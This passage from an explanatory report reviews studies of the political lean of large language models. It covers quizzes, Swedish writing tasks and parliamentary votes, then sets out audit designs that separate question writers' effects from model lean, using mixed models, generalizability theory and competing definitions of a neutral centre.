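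Using questions from the World Values Survey doesn't remove every problem with the questions. One of its statements says it is good to have a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. GPT-4 wrote the reversed version, which praises a democratic leader who works with parliament. If the original counts as right-wing and the reversed version as left-wing, most conservatives would choose the "left-wing" answer. The survey was designed to measure what people think, and Faulborn and colleagues later added the left-right scoring.

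The study also discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier wasn't confident enough in how it had labeled them. If balanced answers were harder to classify than one-sided ones, the remaining answers would exaggerate every model's lean. The models tested are now old, so the study is better evidence about how the choice of survey affects a result than about current systems.

### Why the same order doesn't fix the centre

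*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 newer models on three online quizzes, the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values, with ten runs of each quiz per model. The last two resemble the Political Compass but divide politics into more dimensions. The table shows the published average economic scores, converted to a common scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

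| Quiz | Statements | Models left of centre | Average of all models | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | 62 | 26 | −3.7 | −0.4 |
| SapplyValues | 46 | 25 | −2.2 | +1.5 |
| 8Values | 70 | 25 | −3.5 | +0.4 |

The choice of quiz changed the average by up to 1.5 points, but nearly every model stayed on the left. The exception was Grok 4, which was so close to the centre that its side depended on the quiz.

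Sakhawat and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on phrasing. Seven models took the quizzes with ten different introductions, such as "State your opinion on the following proposition" and "How do you feel about the following proposition". The score of model $m$ with introduction $p$ is then

$$y_{mp} = \mu + \alpha_m + \pi_p + e_{mp}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model is from that average, $\pi_p$ is the effect of the introduction, and $e_{mp}$ is everything else. An analysis of variance calculates how much of the variation in scores comes from each of the last three terms. On the economic scale of 8Values, the differences between models accounted for 98.1% of the variation and the introductions for 0.4%. On the other four scales in the main results, the models accounted for 90 to 97% and the introductions for less than 2%.

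Grok 4.1 Fast had a large influence on these figures. It scored +3.0 on the economic scale of the Political Compass, while the other six models scored between −6.3 and −2.5, so it alone accounted for nearly three quarters of the variation between models. Even without it, the published averages imply that about 97% of the remaining variation lies between models.

The wording of political questions matters. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed contested terms within the questions, some models switched sides. Sakhawat and colleagues did not test such changes; they varied only the sentence before each statement, because rewording a standard questionnaire can make its scores invalid.

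The analysis also can't detect a slant that affects every model equally, because such a slant changes only the overall average $\mu$ and leaves every $\alpha_m$ and all the percentages the same. The results are therefore good evidence that the quizzes can distinguish between models, but they can't be used to locate the centre.

Correlations between quizzes have the same limitation, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Sakhawat and colleagues report that economic scores on the Political Compass correlate at 0.92 with those on 8Values and at 0.91 with those on SapplyValues. These figures seem to come from the seven models with ten introductions each, because 26 models would be too few for the tiny p-values reported. The averages for the 26 models give correlations of only about 0.7 and 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest left of the 26 on the Political Compass but only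 18th on 8Values. Rankings are more consistent across quizzes than absolute positions are, but mainly for models that are far apart.

A scale's name is not a reliable guide to what it measures. The social axis of the Political Compass is supposed to run from libertarian to authoritarian, but its correlation was 0.03 with the authority scale of SapplyValues and 0.72 with the scale for cultural progressivism. Two auditors could therefore both report how "authoritarian" a model is while measuring unrelated things.

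Some evidence suggests that training moves models left. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the base and instruction-trained versions of two Llama 3 models, and the trained version was further left on economics in all six comparisons. The 70B model moved from −0.5 to −4.2 on the Political Compass and from +2.3 to −1.7 on SapplyValues. A slant in the statements would cancel out if it affected both versions equally, but it might not affect them equally. A base model that barely understands the task answers almost at random, which tends to produce a score near the middle however the statements are worded. Training could make the model respond to the statements, including any slant in them.

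A model's quiz score may also predict little about its behaviour on other tasks. The same 26 models rated the political bias of 1,063 news articles, and their quiz scores did not significantly predict the errors in those ratings. With only 26 data points, one per model, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship.

### Writing about Swedish politics

In the Swedish study summarised by Chalmers University of Technology, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with writing instead of giving them the quiz. They took 97 policy proposals from three voting advice applications and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and blog posts, from the set built by Röttger and colleagues. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version.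 Six models produced 148,302 responses, about 1% of them blank, in the weeks before the September 2026 election.

Another model rated each text on its support for the proposal, from −2 to 2. Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the average ratings for the neutral prompts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the country's largest party, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52. The party furthest from each model was 1.78 to 1.92 away. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Grok was almost as close to the right-wing Moderates as to the Social Democrats.

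These distances are a weak test of political agreement. The parties' positions are coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every proposal, and its distance from every party would be between 1 and 2. It would be closest to the party that most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over the stronger options, regardless of that party's views. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its distances depend largely on how firmly each party answered.

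The neutral prompts also seem to have encouraged support for the proposals. One example was a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which presupposes that it should. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, and Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and selection of the proposals may partly explain this.

Two proposals about gender show how large this effect could be. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal the Gender Recognition Act. They are politically opposed, so we can treat them like a statement and its reversal. Half the sum of the two scores estimates the model's tendency to support any proposal, and half the difference estimates its political position.

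| | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Habit of supporting proposals | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Position (+ is progressive) | −1.19 | +0.02 |

The other five models supported both proposals on average, and their two scores cancel almost exactly. Grok supported proposals about as readily as the others did but was clearly conservative on this subject. The two proposals aren't exact opposites, so the figures are approximate.

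A model that argues for whatever proposal it receives will look centrist if the proposals are balanced between left and right. Its place in the middle of Swedish politics would then show that it goes along with the user, but reveal little about its lean. The differences between Grok and the other models are better evidence of lean, because all six received the same prompts. Grok was also more supportive than the others of deporting dual citizens (+1.55 vs. +0.68) and of banning burqas in public (+1.36 vs. +0.54).

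Röttger and colleagues used a similar method in the United States and found that all the models they tested were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Sweden is generally further left, so a model with the same views would be nearer the middle there. Comparing the two studies can't confirm this, because they used different proposals and measured closeness differently.

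### Votes in three parliaments

Chen and colleagues had models vote on 15,765 motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. The models' positions on the political map were more moderate than this pattern suggests. In Norway they were close to the progressive parties, and in Spain between the moderate left and the centre. In the Netherlands they scored between about 4 and 6 on a 0-to-10 economic scale, on both sides of the midpoint.

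A habit of voting yes could affect these results, much as a habit of voting no affected Grok and Mistral in Switzerland. Parties differ in how many motions they support, and a model that votes for almost everything will agree most with the party that does the same. If left-wing parties supported more of the motions, the models' agreement with them would be partly due to this habit. Chen and colleagues could check this by comparing each model with an imaginary voter that votes yes at random, but as often as the model does.

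Drawing the map from the parties' votes can also hide a lean. A model that votes erratically tends to end up in the middle, because its left-wing and right-wing votes cancel out. Several of the models were small and changed some of their votes when the prompt changed.

A separate experiment avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues gave the models the same motions again but said that a particular party had proposed them. They then calculated how much support rose or fell:

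$$\text{change for party } x = \text{support with } x \text{ named} - \text{support with no party named}$$

Most models became less willing to support a motion when it was attributed to a conservative or far-right party, including mainstream conservatives in all three countries. The effect was especially strong for GPT-4o mini. The wording of the motion can't be the cause, because it was the same in both conditions. Some small models behaved differently. Llama 2 7B usually became more supportive whichever party was named, and Mistral 7B became less supportive of motions attributed to nearly every Norwegian party. The experiment measures reactions to party names, so a model could show this bias without preferring left-wing policies.

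In a 2026 Danish study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, the results also depended on the task. When chatbots took positions on statements from a newspaper's candidate test, they landed at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative. When they recommended parties to invented voters, they disproportionately favoured the left-wing Red-Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never recommended the Conservatives as first choice. A single left-right score would miss this pattern, because the favoured parties are spread across the spectrum.

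### The results together

| Source of the questions | Task | Models | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartvote, 67 questions | Choose one of four answers | 66 | Left of parliament's average | Average correlation of −0.77 for eight leading models |
| Swiss referendums, 48 | Vote yes or no | 8 | Centre | Average correlation of +0.34, none significant |
| World Values Survey | Respond in own words | 11 | Left after instruction training, near zero before | At most about halfway to the left end |
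| Three online quizzes | Agree or disagree | 26 | Left on economics for at least 25 | Averages of −2.2 to −3.7 on a scale from −10 to 10 |
| Swedish policy proposals, 107 | Write a text | 6 | No clear party; Grok more conservative | 1.45 to 1.52 from the nearest party, 1.78 to 1.92 from the furthest |
| Motions in three parliaments, 15,765 | Vote for or against | 10 | Left or centre-left | About 4 to 6 out of 10 on economics in the Netherlands |
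| Danish candidate tests | Take a position on statements | Several | Centre or left of centre | Near the Social Democrats |

Audits find a left lean with questions from quiz makers, academics, voting advice applications and politicians, and with the 1,540 survey items from an American pollster in Törnberg and Schimmel's baseline audit. No set of questions put most models clearly on the right. But the lean is often moderate, and it is absent or too small to detect in the Swiss referendums and the Swedish writing tasks.

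The task may matter as much as the questions. The clearest left leans come from studies in which models had to pick an answer or state an opinion, while the Swedish models could write a balanced text. When a critic repeated The Washington Post's test, changing the instructions affected GPT-5.5 more than removing the disputed questions did. The Swiss referendum results don't fit this pattern, since the models had to choose a side and the result was still centrist.

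### What agreement between instruments proves

If several instruments give similar results, it is tempting to treat each one as independent confirmation. Whether this is justified depends on what their writers have in common. Suppose that the result of instrument $j$ is

$$\text{result}_j = b + s + u_j$$

where $b$ is the model's lean, $s$ is a slant that all the instruments share, and $u_j$ is a fault specific to one of them. Averaging many instruments makes the separate faults cancel, but the average approaches $b + s$. If the lean is −1 and the shared slant is −2, three quizzes might give −2.8, −3.0 and −3.2. They agree closely, and they overstate the lean by a factor of three.

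This happened with the short questionnaires on open-minded thinking, which all relied on items about revising beliefs. A similar questionnaire from another team would have added almost nothing.

The three online quizzes all ask for agreement with short statements, many of them about general principles, and assume that agreement reveals an ideology. The similarity of their results therefore mostly shows that the faults specific to each quiz are small on economic questions. The World Values Survey is a stronger check because it has different authors and better documentation. But Faulborn and colleagues' left-right scoring of its statements still depended on the judgement of two of the researchers.

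Agreement between instruments is more convincing when their faults would push the results in opposite directions. On the Political Compass, a tendency to agree with statements moves models to the right, yet nearly all of them came out on the left. Even if the same tendency made models look left-wing on the parliamentary motions, it couldn't explain both results. The motions also came from parties across the spectrum, so a slant shared by academics and quiz makers can't explain why the models agreed with the left on them.

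These arguments support the conclusion that many models lean left of some centre, but the studies use different centres. Barmettler used the average member of the Swiss parliament, the quizzes use the midpoint of their own scales, and Röttger and colleagues compared two groups of American voters. A model with the same views in every study can be on the left in one country and in the middle in another. The differences between models depend less on the choice of centre. Grok 4 was the furthest right of 26 models on the economic scales of all three quizzes, and Grok 4.3 was more conservative than the other five models on migration, crime and gender in Sweden. These results come from different versions of Grok, different subjects and different tasks, so a fault in one set of questions is unlikely to explain both.

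## Audit designs that separate the question writer from the model

Audits by different question writers usually also differ in topics, answer format and scoring, so comparing their results can't show how much the writers contributed to a left-right gap. An auditor can find out by giving several writers the same instructions and putting all their questions to the same models.

### Every writer writes for both sides

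Suppose an auditor recruits four question writers each from the left, right and centre, and adds two language models from different developers as writers. The auditor declares a sampling frame, such as the platforms of the major parties, and draws 40 topics from it at random. Each of the 14 writers drafts one left-coded and one right-coded item on every topic, and every model in the audit answers all 1,120 items.

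In a crossed design, every writer writes items on every topic and for both sides. If left-wing people wrote only the left-coded items and right-wing people only the right-coded ones, a score gap could come from the writers or from the models, and no analysis could separate the two.

The auditor then fits a mixed model, a regression that estimates average effects along with the random variation between topics and between items:

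$$y_{mir} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta x_i + \gamma_m x_i + \delta_g x_i + \tau_t + \iota_i + e_{mir}$$

This is the score of model $m$ on run $r$ of item $i$, which a writer from group $g$ wrote about topic $t$. After the overall average $\mu$, the terms are the model's general level, the side, model by side, writer group by side, topic, item and error. As before, $x_i$ is +1/2 for right-coded items and −1/2 for left-coded ones. The $\gamma$ terms average zero across models and the $\delta$ terms average zero across writer groups, so the expected gap for one model on one group's items is

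$$\text{gap}_{mg} = \beta + \gamma_m + \delta_g$$

Here are invented results for three models, in percentage points.

| Model | Left writers | Right writers | Centre writers | First AI writer | Second AI writer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −22 | −4 | −12 | −17 | −15 | −14 |
| B | −16 | +2 | −6 | −11 | −9 | −8 |
| C | −10 | +8 | 0 | −5 | −3 | −2 |

The model-by-side term, $\gamma_m$, estimates differences in lean between models. It is −6 for A, 0 for B and +6 for C, so each model is 6 points from the next regardless of who wrote the items. The writer-by-side term, $\delta_g$, estimates the writers' effect. It is −8 for the left-wing writers and +10 for the right-wing writers, so switching from left-wing to right-wing writers moves every model 18 points to the right. An auditor would report that model C leans left if all the writers were left-wing, and right if they were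 all right-wing.

The shared side term, $\beta$, is the average of the whole table, −8. In the additive model, it equals the models' average lean minus the average difference in difficulty between right-coded and left-coded items. The three models may really lean left by 8 points on average, or all five groups may have written right-coded items that are 8 points harder. Balancing the writers doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because if the frame contains topics on which the evidence favours the left, even a skilled conservative writer will produce right-coded items that are hard to answer well. The value of $\beta$ also depends on which writers are included, and would be −6.7 without the two AI writers.

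### Refining the design

The auditor needs several writers in each group to separate the effect of their politics from that of their personal habits. Suppose writers with the same politics typically differ by 6 points in the gaps their items produce. With one writer on each side, the margin of error for the difference between left and right writers is about ±17 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. With four on each side, it is about ±8.

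What $\delta_g$ measures also depends on the auditor's instructions to the writers. If all writers receive the same two positions on each topic, $\delta_g$ measures the effect of wording. If they choose the positions themselves, it also includes any tendency to give the other side a fringe view. An auditor could run both versions to see whether wording or the choice of positions matters more.

People may be poor at writing from the viewpoint of a side they oppose. Anthropic wants Claude to pass what it calls the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. An auditor can give question writers the same test by asking conservatives whether the right-coded items sound like something a conservative would say, without revealing who wrote them.

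In the equation, each writer group shifts all models equally. To test this assumption, the auditor can add an interaction term between model, writer group and side. The term matters most if a model in the audit also wrote some of the items, since items in its own wording may be easier for it to answer. Two AI writers may also add less variety than two people. Barmettler found that leading models from 19 families gave the same answers to the Swiss questionnaire 92.3% of the time on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians within a single party.

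Part of the question writers' effect may come from models adjusting their answers to the politics that an item's wording reveals, as they adjusted to the askers in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. An auditor could test this by putting the same introduction before every item and checking whether the effect shrinks.

### How many writers, items and runs

Generalizability theory helps auditors decide how to allocate a limited number of answers. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is now a standard reference. The theory treats a score as one of many that researchers could have obtained with other acceptable questions, writers or occasions. Questions, writers and occasions are each a "facet". Researchers first run a G-study to estimate how much variance comes from each facet. They then use those estimates in a D-study to predict how precise other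 designs would be.

Suppose a G-study gives these invented variances, in squared percentage points.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences in lean between models | 36 |
| Writer's effect on every model's gap | 64 |
| Writer's extra effect on one model's gap | 9 |
| Difficulty of an item for all models | 225 |
| Extra difficulty of an item for one model | 100 |
| Differences between runs | 100 |

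To keep the example simple, each item has its own topic, so the item variances include differences between topics. With $n_w$ writers, $n_i$ items (half on each side) and $n_r$ runs, the error variance for comparing models is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{relative}} = \frac{9}{n_w} + \frac{4 \times 100}{n_i} + \frac{4 \times 100}{n_i n_r}$$

The factor of 4 appears because a gap is the difference between two averages, each based on half of the items. If the auditor wants to report one model's gap by itself, the effects that all models share no longer cancel:

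$$\sigma^2_{\text{absolute}} = \sigma^2_{\text{relative}} + \frac{64}{n_w} + \frac{4 \times 225}{n_i}$$

The generalizability coefficient is the real variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error. A coefficient of 1 would mean another set of writers and items would place the models in exactly the same relative positions. For 30 items from one writer, run 10 times, the relative error is 9 + 13.3 + 1.3 = 23.7, and the coefficient is 36 / (36 + 23.7), or 0.60.

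| Design (300 answers per model) | Coefficient | Margin of error for one model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 items, one writer, 10 runs | 0.60 | ±21.3 points |
| 300 items, one writer, one run | 0.76 | ±17.4 points |
| 30 items, five writers, 10 runs | 0.69 | ±15.1 points |
| 300 items, five writers, one run | 0.89 | ±8.8 points |

Replacing repeated runs with new items helps in both cases, as the formula for item variance predicts, but it helps much less when one writer produces all the items. Even an unlimited number of items from one writer would leave a margin of ±16.7 points and a coefficient of 0.80. Thirty items from five writers are better than 300 from one for estimating a single model's gap.

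An auditor who treats the writers as fixed can leave the writer terms out of the margin of error, but the result then applies only to questions by those writers. The margin of error also doesn't account for any slant that all the writers share.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured a similar limit in benchmarks where a model grades the answers. Some graders favour particular models, and adding questions doesn't average this out. On MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, a single grader from a panel of six current models could not reach a coefficient of 0.80 with any number of questions. Comparing answers in pairs raised the limit to 0.99, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often. A bias audit with a single grader has the same weakness, so its G-study should include graders as another facet.

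*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, shows how repeated runs can mislead. Three models graded pieces of writing under four versions of the instructions. Repeated runs of the same model and instructions agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94, but the coefficient for a single grade was only 0.74 when differences between models and instructions counted as error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, whereas four grades from two models and two versions of the instructions raised it to 0.88.

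Real data show the same pattern. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways of allocating a fixed number of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on a D-study. In Messing's applications to safety and ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so accurate margins of error would be about two to three times as wide.

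Amayuelas and colleagues ran something close to a G-study of a political audit. They had models write arguments for and against, as well as neutral texts, and scored each neutral text by its position between the same model's arguments. Model, language and topic together explained only 12% of the variance, and model-related terms accounted for about an eighth of that 12%. The other 88% was variation among texts by the same model in the same language on the same topic, each written in response to a differently worded prompt.

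They attribute this 88% to wording, because it didn't shrink when they removed the randomness from the models' answers. But they also estimate that differences between prompts can explain at most 45% of it. Some of the rest is probably error in the scoring, which agreed only weakly with human ratings of individual texts. Whether the cause is wording or scoring error, one text is weak evidence of a model's position.

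A G-study also needs enough levels of each facet, such as enough writers or models. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. If an auditor used only three writers, the estimate of how much writers differ would be almost as imprecise.

### Where to put zero

A crossed design leaves the shared side term unexplained, so the auditor needs an outside standard. In practice, a standard supplies a reference set of answers whose lean the auditor defines as zero. If those answers go through the same scoring, any gap they receive must come from difficulty. Subtracting it leaves the model's lean:

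$$b_m = \text{gap}_m - \text{gap}_{\text{reference}}$$

If the reference answers had a gap of −5 in the invented example, the three models would lean by −9, −3 and +3. This calculation assumes the items are equally hard for the reference and the models, and the dispute would then be about the choice of reference.

The median voter's position has the strongest democratic claim to be the standard for a model's answers. If voters differ along a single line from left to right, that position beats any other in a majority vote, and pollsters can estimate it. But voters differ in more than one way. In the data of Stray and colleagues, views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal-conservative dimension. On a yes-or-no question, this standard also requires the model to side with the majority, however narrow. GPT-5.4's votes in the Swiss referendums would be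 nearly perfect by this standard, even though almost half of voters took the other side in some of them.

An auditor can define the centre as the point equally far from the supporters of each party. This treats the parties symmetrically, and the auditor can calculate the point from existing surveys, as Törnberg and Schimmel did for Democrats and Republicans. But one party's supporters can move the centre by changing their views. Suppose Democrats average 20 and Republicans 70 on a 100-point left-right scale, so the midpoint is 45. If Republicans move to 90, the midpoint becomes 55, and a model that stayed at 45 now counts as left-leaning. With many parties, there may be no such point. Chen and colleagues place parties on a two-dimensional map, where usually no position is equally far from four or more of them.

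These two standards can give opposite results even on one question. If higher scores are further right, the median voter is at 40, and the midpoint between the parties is 45, a model at 43 is right of the median voter but left of the midpoint.

Equal satisfaction asks users whether they approve of an answer and doesn't require the model to hold a position. Stray and colleagues first exclude any answer that another answer could beat with one side without losing approval from the other. From the remaining set $P$, they choose the answer with the smallest difference in approval between the two sides:

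$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

The first step is necessary because equal approval could mean that both sides are equally unhappy. Conservatives and liberals approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, at 0.60 and 0.61, but both approved more of GPT-5.4's two-paragraph answers, at 0.68 and 0.69. These answers came closest to the standard on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, each side's approval of them was less than 10% below its approval of answers that took its own side.

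Approval also depends on how willing people are to hear from opponents. When an answer included the other side's view as well as their own, approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. If one side objects to any mention of its opponents, a developer who equalises approval will have to favour that side. Stray and colleagues limit their standard to disputes about values, which facts alone can't settle.

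Experts can assess factual answers better because they can recognise when a balanced answer would be misleading. *NewsBench* (2026) and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describe flowcharts that experts helped to develop. The experts sort prompts into types, such as factual questions, requests to argue for one side and prompts with false premises, and apply a different standard to each. For *NewsBench*, experts also independently labelled about 300 answers for neutrality, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

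The objection to relying on experts is that they have political views too, and a single senior expert decided the hardest cases. Written rules don't remove the need for judgement. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gives its graders a definition based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which requires articles to present all significant viewpoints proportionally, but someone still has to decide which viewpoints are significant. Both expert projects concede that other definitions of neutrality may be equally good.

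Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no standard can be truly neutral, because moderate views are also a political position and even a refusal to answer can help the stronger side. But they think neutrality comes in degrees and is worth approximating. An auditor can apply this by calculating the shared side term against several standards. If the models lean left by all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of these standards the auditor chooses. Readers need to know if the direction changes from one standard to another.

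### Has any audit used opposing writers?

No published political audit appears to have recruited writers from opposing sides and had each of them write questions for both sides. OpenAI describes the five questions on each of its topics as "written from different political perspectives", but doesn't identify the writers. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's field audit, Democrats and Republicans asked ChatGPT questions from their own accounts, but the researchers had written the questions.

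Stray and colleagues came closest to isolating the question writer's effect. They took 200 prompts from Reddit, ten on each issue, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Ordinary users wrote the posts, so the wording didn't come from one research team, although the researchers selected and lightly edited them. But people usually post in favour of their own side, so the writer's politics and the prompt's slant nearly always coincide. Measuring the writer's effect would require comparing conservative questions written by conservatives with versions written by liberals, and the liberal versions are missing.

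### Catching faults before the audit

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them. For an audit, a left-wing and a right-wing writer could draft each pair of items together and keep only the pairs in which they both accept both items. The history of the open-minded thinking scale is evidence that like-minded writers miss faults, but it doesn't prove that mixed teams find them.

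An auditor could test the method by adding mixed pairs to the crossed design as a sixth writer group. If collaboration works, the gaps on their items should vary less between pairs than the gaps on single writers' items vary between writers. Paired writers might agree only on bland questions that every model answers evenly, so the auditor should also check whether the items still distinguish between models.

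In a blind sensitivity review, people from the left and the right mark loaded or unfair wording without knowing who wrote an item or how any model answered it. Reviews like this miss faults. Wachter and colleagues had eight experts and peers rate each of their statements as valid, in need of rephrasing or unsuitable, but the final inventory still contained the double-barrelled statement about national pride. American school tests still contained questions with differential item functioning even after their writers had tried to remove anything unfair.

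Pretesting can find problems that reviewers overlook. For example, a split sample showed how much the word "belief" mattered in the scale of open-minded thinking. But a pretest on people may not show what is hard for a model. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, reports that the difficulty labels writers gave to a set of advanced science questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. Auditors should therefore also pretest items on models that won't be part of the audit.

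Auditors also need to choose carefully which questions to keep. Anand selected the benchmark questions on which models' scores differed most, and differences between models then accounted for 16.6% of the variance, compared with 4 to 5% on two public benchmarks. Selecting questions this way in a political audit would favour divisive ones and make the models look further apart than they are on ordinary questions.

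Preregistration means publishing the rules for choosing items and analysing answers before collecting any data, so that an auditor can't adjust them to suit the results. Messing cites a re-evaluation of research that used models to label data, which showed that a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects by choosing a convenient model and prompt. This shows how much freedom researchers have without fixed rules, but it doesn't measure how well preregistration restrains them.

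*Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of how models treat countries in international conflicts, shows that some of this is practical. Its researchers finalised the plans for a human study and one of their experiments before collecting data. They also stored every answer with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. An auditor could do the same with the item rules.

Keeping an audit's questions hidden prevents developers from training their models on them. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so any developer can train on them. Claude models also did well on The Stochastic Parrot's new pairs, which is mildly reassuring, but there were too few pairs to detect a small effect from such training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has begun independent evaluations with blind datasets, although the program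 is not specifically about politics.

Readers of a political audit can't judge whether hidden questions are fair. To address this, the auditor could divide the items at random, publish one half and keep the other secret until the next edition. Reviewers from the left and the right would see the hidden half under a confidentiality agreement. If a new model has a gap of −2 on the public items and −10 on the hidden ones, while older models have about the same gap on both halves, the new model's developer has probably trained it on the public half.

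### What to publish

Many evaluations omit even basic information. Anand examined 628 AI papers and found that only 17 to 20% stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. An audit that reports a left-right gap should publish:

- the sampling frame, the method of drawing topics from it, and the topics left out
- every item with its side, topic and writer, including rejected drafts and the reasons for rejecting them, with any hidden items to follow when the auditor retires them
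- the writers' politics and the instructions they received
- the pretest results, including each position's support among that party's voters
- the model versions, dates, system prompts and raw answers
- the scoring key or grading instructions, and how well the graders agree with people from both sides
- separate average scores for left-coded and right-coded items, for each model and writer group
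- a margin of error that accounts for the choice of items and writers
- the standard that defines zero, and the result under at least one other standard
- the rules set in advance, and any departures from them
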